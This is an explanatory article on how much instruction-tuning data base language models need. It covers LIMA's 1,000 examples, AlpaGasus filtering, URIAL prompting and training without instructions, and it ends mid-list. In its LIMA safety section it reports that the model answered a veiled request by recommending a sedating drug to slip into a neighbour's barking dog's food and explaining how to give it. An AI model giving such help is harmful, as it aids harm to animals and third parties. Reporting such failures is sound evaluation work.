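# How much instruction data a pretrained language model needs, and when more of it shifts the model away from its pretraining

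## What does instruction tuning change in a pretrained language model?

Instruction tuning is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers train a language model on pairs of instructions and responses until it replies to requests. They start from a *base model*, which can continue any text but doesn't reliably answer. It has been through pretraining, the long first stage on web pages, books and code, but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Instruction tuning takes far less data, but researchers disagree about how much less, and their datasets range from about a thousand examples to many millions. People in the field often call the resulting model "aligned", which here means only that it follows instructions as an assistant would, not that it has good values.

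### Why a base model may not answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an illustrative example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" is appended, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that came next in the training text more probable.

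A model trained this way continues a question with whatever usually follows such questions in its training data, whether or not that is an answer. Often it is, because web pages contain many lists of frequently asked questions. So, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a good model that reads a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", will give "Charles" a high probability. But the web also contains quizzes and worksheets. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives this as the reason base models sometimes respond to questions with more questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. A model can do this even if it has learned that the capital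 of France is Paris.

In a well-known example, OpenAI's GPT-3 received the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences". In the sample in the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, it continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", as though the prompt were one line in a list of such prompts. InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, explained that people went to the Moon, took pictures and "sent them back to the earth so we could all see them", in a reply printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

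Newer base models still do this. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports a test of Ministral-3-8B-Base, a model from December 2025, with the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model produced the top of a homework-help page, including user IDs and timestamps.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) divides what tuning has to teach into two parts. The model should learn to treat the prompt as an instruction rather than a pattern to extend, so that it does not answer a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. It should also learn which responses to that instruction are desirable.

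### The training loss

Instruction tuning is one use of *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further training that raises the probability of given responses. Developers first put every example into a fixed layout: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end marker. The end marker is how the model learns to stop. For an instruction $x$ and a response of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

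$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For each token in the example response, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to that token, given the instruction and the earlier tokens of the response. It then averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities and changes the weights slightly to lower this average.

Instruction tuning uses the pretraining loss but leaves out the instruction tokens, which practitioners call *masking*. The model still conditions on the instruction but isn't trained to predict it, since an assistant doesn't need to write its users' questions. Without masking, long prompts can also dominate the average loss. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained on a sample of the Flan V2 collection in which prompts averaged 356 tokens and responses 31, so more than nine-tenths of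 the tokens in an unmasked loss would have come from the prompts.

Masking the instruction tokens is a convention, and it sometimes gives worse results. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained Meta's Llama 2 7B with and without counting the instruction tokens in the loss. With 2,996 training examples, counting them raised the average score over 18 benchmark tasks from 46.6 to 49.0. With 13,533 examples that had long instructions and short responses, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a stronger model compares responses, from 4.4% to 9.8%. The benefit was greatest with small datasets and with short responses, and Shi and colleagues attribute it to reduced overfitting.

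The quantity inside the sum is called the token's *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one quarter has a surprisal of 2 bits. In the example above, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and a surprisal of 1.18 bits, while "the" has a probability of 0.77 and a surprisal of 0.38 bits, for an average of 0.78 bits. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the average surprisal, here about 1.72. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* interprets it as a branching factor, the number of choices the model in effect faces at each step. A model that gives the whole text probability 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V words has a perplexity of V.

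Training programs mostly use natural logarithms, so a reported loss of 1.0 corresponds to 1.44 bits per token and a perplexity of 2.72. A model with low perplexity on a set of responses assigns them high probability, but they may still be wrong or unhelpful. Researchers also compare the tuned model's token probabilities with those of its base, usually using KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

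### What "how much data" can mean

An *example* is one distinct instruction with its response. An *epoch* is one pass through all the examples, and most training runs make several. Each use of an example in training is a *presentation*, so 1,000 examples over five epochs make 5,000 presentations. An *update step* is one change to the weights, made after a batch of presentations.

These counts can differ greatly. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). That is about 208,000 presentations, which would take about 810 update steps in batches of 256, the size Lambert gives for the later training of the OLMo 2 models. Showing 208,000 different examples once each would take the same number of presentations and steps but include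 sixteen times as many distinct instructions.

Repeating the data did help in that case. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models began to overfit after one epoch, as measured by the loss on held-out examples, but human ratings of the responses kept improving with more epochs.

The number of examples also doesn't show how long their responses are, which matters because only response tokens enter the loss. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues compared, responses averaged 358 tokens in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared, and 31 tokens in the Flan V2 sample. A thousand ShareGPT examples therefore provide more than eleven times as many response tokens for training as a thousand Flan V2 examples.

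Fine-tuning methods also differ in how many weights they train. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, arranged as pairs of narrow matrices. This requires much less computing power than updating every weight, but the two methods may change the model by different amounts even on identical data.

### What comes after instruction tuning

After SFT, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank alternative responses and trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for instruction tuning, about a million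 preference pairs, and about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

The order of the training stages is not fixed. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning. Because a released assistant may have gone through several stages, its behavior is weak evidence of what instruction tuning does alone. InstructGPT's answer about the Moon, for example, came from its whole training sequence. The clearest evidence about how much instruction data a model needs comes from experiments that stop after SFT.

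### Format, content and ability

Instruction tuning may change the *format* of a response, meaning whether it answers the prompt or merely continues it, its tone and length, whether it uses lists, and where it stops. Tuning may also change the *content*, meaning the claims, recommendations and refusals in the response, and it may change the *abilities* behind the response, such as solving equations or writing code that runs.

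Two outputs in Lambert differ mostly in format. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B already gives the right name, "George W. Bush", but then runs on to the governor of Florida and fragments of what looks like a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which went through all three stages of that recipe, gives the same name in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms, and stops. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) proposes a score for format alone. It uses a classifier to label responses as answer-like or continuation-like, and the score is the ratio of the two. The score deliberately excludes quality, so a model whose answers are all wrong can still get a perfect score.

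Instruction tuning can change the content of a model's responses without changing its abilities. Jurafsky and Martin report a 2024 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction dataset was enough to make a model's responses substantially less harmful. One of the questions was how to embezzle money. Learning to decline such a question does not by itself remove the information from the model.

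Ability is the hardest of these to isolate, because it can only be tested through the model's responses. Wang and colleagues tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, separately on each of twelve datasets. Before tuning, it solved 14.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 40.0% after training on 100,000 examples with written-out reasoning, but 4.0% after training on 96,913 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of converted benchmark tasks. Much of the drop was probably due to format, because training on terse benchmark answers is more likely to have stopped the model from writing out its working than to have erased its arithmetic. The rise to 40.0% is also ambiguous, since the reasoning examples may have taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had.

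OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) favors the second reading for InstructGPT. It describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a more general form of this view, in which pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability and alignment supplies only the format. Lambert thinks the hypothesis holds at most for light training and fails for current frontier models, whose developers use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

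### How large the early datasets were

The first large instruction datasets came from existing benchmarks. Researchers wrote a template, such as a film review followed by "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?", and filled it in with thousands of reviews that already had labels. Each example took almost no work to produce, and researchers hoped that a model trained on enough different tasks would follow instructions for tasks it had never seen. By 2022 the collections had grown to at least 10 million examples.

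| Dataset | Year | Where the responses came from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 2021 | Existing benchmarks (61 tasks) | 193,000 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 2022 | Existing benchmarks (1,600 tasks) | 12 million |
| Flan 2022 | 2022 | Existing benchmarks (1,836 tasks) | 15 million |
| OPT-IML | 2022 | Existing benchmarks (2,000 tasks) | 18 million |
| InstructGPT, SFT stage | 2022 | Hired labelers | 13,000 |
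| Self-Instruct | 2022 | GPT-3 | 82,439 |
| Alpaca | 2023 | A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 | 52,002 |
| Dolly | 2023 | Employees of the company Databricks | 15,011 |

The sizes are from Jurafsky and Martin, Wang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues.

InstructGPT gave an early sign that dataset size was not decisive. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on 13,000 demonstrations and, separately, on about a million examples from each of two benchmark collections, FLAN and T0. The FLAN and T0 models both did slightly worse than the one tuned on demonstrations. The comparison favored the small dataset, because the test prompts and many of its training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the other two datasets were each more than seventy times larger.

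Stanford's Alpaca brought this point to a much wider public. Its 52,002 machine-written examples, about one for every 290 in Flan 2022, were enough to make Meta's LLaMA feel like ChatGPT. But Lambert recalls that people judged these early models mostly on "vibes", and when Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 13B on the Alpaca data, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 14.5% to 9.5%. When they used a version of the dataset with the same number of examples but responses from GPT-4, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.9% to 63.1%. The true improvement was probably smaller, because GPT-4 was also the judge and tends to favor longer responses, and the new ones were two and a half times as long. Still, if better responses could produce even part of that gain without more examples, a model might not need all 52,000.

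## Are 1,000 examples enough?

The best-known estimate of how few examples are enough is 1,000, from *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment") by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, on exactly that many examples and used no reinforcement learning. People who compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with Alpaca and the commercial assistants of the time often liked its responses as much or better.

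The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

The corollary doesn't specify how small the set of examples must be, or what a model must do to count as sufficiently tuned, so it is hard to say which result would have refuted it. Success wouldn't prove the hypothesis either, because a large network might learn quickly enough for 1,000 examples to teach it some content as well as a format.

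### The dataset and the training run

Zhou and colleagues took 750 examples from community websites, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 text-generation tasks. The 1,000 examples total about 750,000 tokens.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
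| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Zhou and colleagues took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the top answer to each if it had a score of at least 10. They removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. From wikiHow, they used the titles of how-to articles as prompts and the articles as responses. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. They give the effort of producing such examples as the main limitation of the approach.

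Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA, but its responses are much shorter. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) report an average response length of 51 tokens for Alpaca and 531 for LIMA, so Alpaca has only about five times as many response tokens to train on.

Training ran for 15 epochs in batches of 32. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity on held-out text did not predict the quality of the responses, so they used 50 further prompts to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. By then the model had been trained on 5,000 to 10,000 examples, counting repeats, in roughly 160 to 310 update steps. The figure of 1,000 leaves out the 50 prompts and the human judgment used to choose the checkpoint.

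### How people rated the responses

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of researchers on the project. They acknowledge that contact between the two groups of researchers affected the data. Crowd workers saw two anonymized responses to each prompt and chose the better one or said neither was significantly better.

The main result in the LIMA paper's abstract is that the model's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists LIMA's wins and losses separately, so the share of ties can be found by subtraction.

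| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 consists of 18% wins and 25% ties. Counting ties the same way gives GPT-4 82%. The LessWrong critique estimates that people would have chosen LIMA over GPT-4 about 29% of the time if ties weren't allowed, and it calls the paper misleading. That seems harsh because the abstract mentions the ties, though "equivalent" is a generous word for two responses when neither is significantly better. Even an 18% win rate was surprising for a model with so little tuning.

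Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B holds the base model fixed, because Zhou and colleagues made that version themselves by tuning LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The commercial models differed in pretraining as well as tuning, so results against them are weak evidence about instruction data. Raschka (2023), in *LLM Tuning & Dataset Perspectives*, regretted the lack of an obvious control, LLaMA 65B tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The win over Alpaca doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the two datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, how long they are and how carefully anyone checked them. It shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 mediocre ones, but more good examples might still have helped.

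One objection in the LessWrong critique is that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, though later researchers did. A commenter replied that human ratings are generally better evidence than benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. But Raschka describes another 2023 study in which crowd workers gave high ratings to models that imitated ChatGPT, although those models had mostly learned its style, not its factual accuracy. LIMA's training data did not come from ChatGPT, but its evaluation relied on the same kind of rater. If raters respond mainly to style, a preference test will favor the hypothesis, because style is what a small dataset should teach if the hypothesis is right.

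Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA's responses to 50 prompts without comparing them to another model's. They rated 25 excellent, passed 19 and failed 6. Most of these prompts had a training example of a similar format, such as advice or letter writing, so they assembled a set of 20 that did not. Of those responses, 9 were excellent, 7 passed and 4 failed. The failure rate rose from 12% to 20%, but with 20 prompts that is a difference of one or two responses.

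### What a handful of examples changed

Some of the most interesting results in LIMA involve far fewer than 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues found early on that the model often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, so they added six examples with structural requirements to the training data, including a product page with set headings. Before this, the model answered a request for a coffee shop's marketing plan by mostly listing what such a plan would include. Afterwards it worked through the requested headings, with goals, target audiences, tactics and a budget, although the training data contained no marketing plans. This evidence is informal, since they tried only a few prompts and published two.

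Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on conversations. Each of the 1,000 examples has one request and one response, and in 6 of 10 live conversations LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. They then added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They preferred the new model's responses in 7 of the 10 conversations and saw no difference in the other 3.

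Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught a model what a conversation is. As Zhou and colleagues conclude, the model had probably learned that in pretraining, and the examples brought out the ability. But the result also suggests that 1,000 examples aren't always enough. A thousand examples without dialogues left the model poor at dialogue, and 994 without structured answers left it unreliable at producing them. For behavior of this kind, whether the dataset includes any examples of it seems to matter more than how large the dataset is.

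The safety results are weaker. The training data included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, to which Zhou and colleagues wrote full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. One user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, and LIMA recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues report no results for a model trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much those examples contributed. They also didn't give the 30 prompts to the other assistants, as the LessWrong critique points out, so we can't tell whether 80% was good for the time.

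### The test of quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues varied the training data for the smaller LLaMA 7B. They used at least 2,000 examples because training on 1,000 was possible but less stable, a sign that the number needed depends on the base model. For each test prompt, they sampled five responses and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

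Zhou and colleagues first compared a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 wikiHow examples. Both sets have good responses, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher, which they attribute to its more diverse prompts, though they acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. They then removed the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data, still using 2,000 examples, and the score fell by half a point.

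To test quantity, LIMA repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples, up to 16 times the smallest set, and the score did not improve. This is the paper's most direct evidence that more data doesn't help, but it is narrower than people often assume.

The larger sets only added questions from the same sites, with answers that had passed the same filters, so they did little to broaden the kinds of request the model saw. They may also have been slightly worse on average, if Zhou and colleagues took the highest-scoring questions first and moved down the ranking for more. They limit their conclusion to quantity "alone" and suggest that diversity has to grow, but they did not test a large dataset that was also more diverse.

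The grading scale is a bigger problem, because none of its six descriptions mentions whether the answer is correct. ChatGPT was told to give a 4 to a clear, complete and detailed answer with some repetition, a 5 to a very helpful one with poor organization, and a 6 to one that explicitly used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. ChatGPT may have marked down errors anyway, but a model that got better at mathematics without changing the layout of its answers could easily have received the same score.

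The experiment suggests that a 7B model's presentation of its answers improves little with Stack Exchange examples beyond the first few thousand. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis with respect to format, but it doesn't show whether more examples, or different ones, would improve the model's abilities. It also gives no particular support to the figure of 1,000, because Zhou and colleagues report no 65B model tuned on a much smaller or larger dataset of the same kind.

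### Two other claims for small datasets

Other researchers reached similar conclusions in 2023, but they defined success differently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked whether a program could do the selecting that Zhou and colleagues had done by hand. They had ChatGPT score each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on this subset with Alpaca's training script, and the smaller dataset cut the 7B model's training time from 80 minutes to 14.

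GPT-4 compared the filtered version's responses with Alpaca's, judging each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one it read first, and favored the filtered version on all four test sets. Three human raters also favored it on a smaller sample of 160 prompts, with 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. Training on 9,000 random examples produced worse results than training on the selected ones, so the gain came from the selection and not from the smaller number.

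Training on more of the good data gave better results. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the selected examples, both did worse than the model trained on all 9,000, although 6,000 were enough to match the full Alpaca dataset. AlpaGasus is therefore rather poor evidence that good examples stop helping, though it is good evidence that bad ones do harm. Filtering also lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 40.9% to 38.8%. It removed 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85 of 718, and coding was among the skills on which the smaller dataset showed no advantage.

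*Maybe Only 0.5% Data Is Needed* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Galactica 1.3B, a small model pretrained on scientific text, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The full dataset was a set of benchmark tasks from a collection called P3, with 383 million tokens. From the inference examples, the researchers selected about 16,000, or 1.9 million tokens. They represented each example as a vector and chose points spread out so that every example had a selected one near it.

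In this study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model never had to write a response. Accuracy was 39.2% before tuning, 54.1% after training on the full dataset, and 56.6% after training on the selected 0.5%. But most of what the selection left out was irrelevant to the test, because the full dataset included three other kinds of task and ten different wordings of the instructions. When they trained on all the inference examples in a single wording, ten times as many as in the small set, accuracy reached 63.0%, which was 6.4 percentage points higher than with the small set. They tested only inference, and they say the findings may apply only to that task. The selected 0.5% of P3 also contains sixteen times as many examples as LIMA had.

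### What later work kept

The figure of 1,000 examples has held up fairly well for chat responses. In *LIMIT* (2023), Jha and colleagues tuned two MPT models, with 7 and 30 billion weights, on between 1,000 and 60,000 examples and found that 1,000 to 6,000 were enough for good performance on both benchmarks and model-graded tests. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), Shen, Qin and colleagues describe it as a recurring finding that small, curated datasets rival much larger, weakly filtered ones.

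The examples don't need to be carefully curated by hand. Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against the same base tuned on LIMA's data and lost 28.3%. Response length alone doesn't explain the difference, since the two models averaged 225 and 212 tokens per response. The AlpaGasus filter had missed most of these examples because ChatGPT scored them only 3.5 out of 5. On Llama 2 13B, the longest examples beat LIMA's only after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. Zhao and colleagues also report that models tuned on the original 1,000 still trailed those trained on better instruction collections or on human preferences.

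The hypothesis itself is more disputed. Critics such as Lambert have objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which shouldn't happen if the model already has the ability and lacks only the format. Reasoning is the usual example. Work following *LIMA* found that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that reasoning ability may not be as superficial.

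Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think that part of this dispute comes from the wording, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". They replace these terms with a measure of how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, this is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

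$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The length includes any training data, added weights or prompt that the program uses, so a small dataset like LIMA's and a small set of LoRA weights are both ways to write a short program. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would take a very long program from scratch take only a short one with a pretrained model. No one can compute the minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs of all these types and used their lengths as upper bounds.

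Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, a program as short as 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly. But models fresh from pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes before performance leveled off. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. The researchers don't say how short a program has to be for the adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line.

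## Can a base model follow instructions with fewer examples, or none?

A base model can become a passable assistant with far fewer than 1,000 training examples. Researchers have done this with three examples in a prompt, and even with a short list of hand-written rules and no training. These experiments help explain what LIMA's 1,000 examples contributed, because a model doesn't have to learn from those examples what it can already do without them.

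### Three examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the base model's weights unchanged and put the examples in its prompt. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011 tokens before every question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with answers. One question is about types of renewable energy, one has the model play a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one is about how to torture a friend who stole money. The user's question comes last, so a model that continues the document will answer it in the same manner. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt.

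Lin and colleagues wrote the three answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly restatement of the question, numbered points where they suited the subject, and a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, makes constructive suggestions and explains the ethical problem.

They tested the method on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the responses to the 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the responses to the 200 harmful ones for safety. The scores below are averages over the six qualities.

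| Base model | Question in a plain template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, three examples did slightly better than the developer's own tuning, which for Llama 2 included reinforcement learning. Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with even one example. The choice of examples mattered little, since Mistral 7B scored 4.64 with a different set of three. Their style probably mattered more, because Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no description of the assistant.

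The test suited URIAL because its examples were written to display several of the qualities the judges graded. Much of the gain on Llama 2 7B came from the safety score, which rose from 1.57 to 4.29, and one of the three examples shows how to handle a harmful request. But helpfulness also rose, from 3.05 to 4.22. Lin and colleagues don't recommend replacing tuning with URIAL in every case, and they expect that mathematics, coding and interactive agents may still need tuning.

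*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports less favorable results on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. In all nine pairs of models, the developer's tuned model averaged higher than the base model with URIAL. The difference was small for Llama 2 70B (7.20 against 7.11) but large for Llama 3 70B (8.74 against 6.40) and GPT-4 (8.99 against 6.50). The tuned models had often been through reinforcement learning too, so these results don't show how URIAL compares with light tuning.

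Much of the gap came from the second turn of the conversation. Each of URIAL's examples has only one question and one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA improved similarly when its developers added 30 dialogues.

Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Its code always picks the most probable next token and penalizes repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. The base model did much worse when Zhao and colleagues drew tokens at random in proportion to their probability, while the tuned model hardly changed. So one effect of tuning is to make the model reliable under random sampling, by lowering the probability of continuations that lead to bad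 responses. Never sampling those continuations gives a base model part of this benefit without tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of changing each part of the prompt. Removing the description of the assistant made little difference. Removing the questions and keeping only the answers barely lowered Mistral's score, from 6.99 to 6.94. Removing the answers and keeping only the questions lowered it to 5.90, below the 6.52 it scored with no examples, and matching each answer with the wrong question lowered it to 5.04. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what an answer looks like, though mismatched pairs can still mislead it about how answers relate to questions.

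A few examples in the prompt can replace a small tuning run on single questions, but prompting doesn't generalize as well. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same examples from SkillMix, a high-quality dataset, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. On the first turn of a conversation, prompting and tuning worked about equally well for Mistral up to about 50 examples. Tuning kept improving beyond that, while prompting had leveled off after 10 to 30. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting when there were few examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. On the second turn, tuning was clearly better for both models, even though it used the same single-turn examples.

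### What the training data can leave out

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford returned to fine-tuning, but with training data that lacked something instruction tuning seems to need. They compared each resulting model with the same base model tuned normally on LIMA's data, using AlpacaEval win rates corrected for response length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

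| Change to the base model | Training examples | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
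| Three hand-written rules | 0 | 24.4% | not tested |

Hewitt and colleagues first replaced every instruction in LIMA's data with an empty string. Training could then raise the probability of good responses in general, $p(y)$, but could not teach the model which response belongs to which instruction, $p(y \mid x)$. The resulting models still answered questions, and won about 43% of comparisons with models tuned on both instructions and responses.

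Responses often begin by restating the question, which would put the instructions back into the training data. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find and rewrite the 99 responses that did this, and OLMo's win rate stayed at about 43%. They also replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in the layout with "A" and "B", in case those words indicated the task to the model. Llama's win rate fell only to 41.8%.

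The result shows that tuning need not teach a model how to match responses to instructions, and a further test suggests that the base model can already do so. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions from Alpaca and checked whether a model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. Base Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%. The base model ranks good answers sensibly relative to each other, but it gives something else, such as another question, a higher probability than any of them. Raising the probability of all good answers together is therefore enough to make the right one the most probable.

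To test whether a model needs to see the broad range of responses that an assistant should give, Hewitt and colleagues trained each model on a single kind of task, with responses that would be wrong for almost any other request. A model trained only on poems still answered most other requests in ordinary prose, and beat the normally tuned Llama in 22.9% of comparisons.

The model trained on mathematics problems tended to end its answers on any subject with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in that dataset do. Otherwise, it followed the dataset's style closely only when a new request resembled a mathematics problem. So a model can give the kinds of responses users want, at least at a basic level, without being trained on examples of them. But not every dataset works. The model trained on chess games answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that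 this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, which makes the opening moves very easy to learn.

**No training.** Even if a tuned model changes few of the base model's choices, as Lin and colleagues found by comparing them token by token, it might be hard to know which ones to change. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves and still be unable to tell which of its other moves are bad. To find out whether the changes are complicated, they wrote some by hand. A rule gives each possible next token $w$ a score, $r(w, x)$ is the sum of its scores after the text $x$, and the adjusted probability is

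$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_v p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\, e^{r(v,x)}}$$

A score of 1 multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7 before the division that makes the probabilities sum to one, and a score of −5 divides it by about 148. There were three rules:

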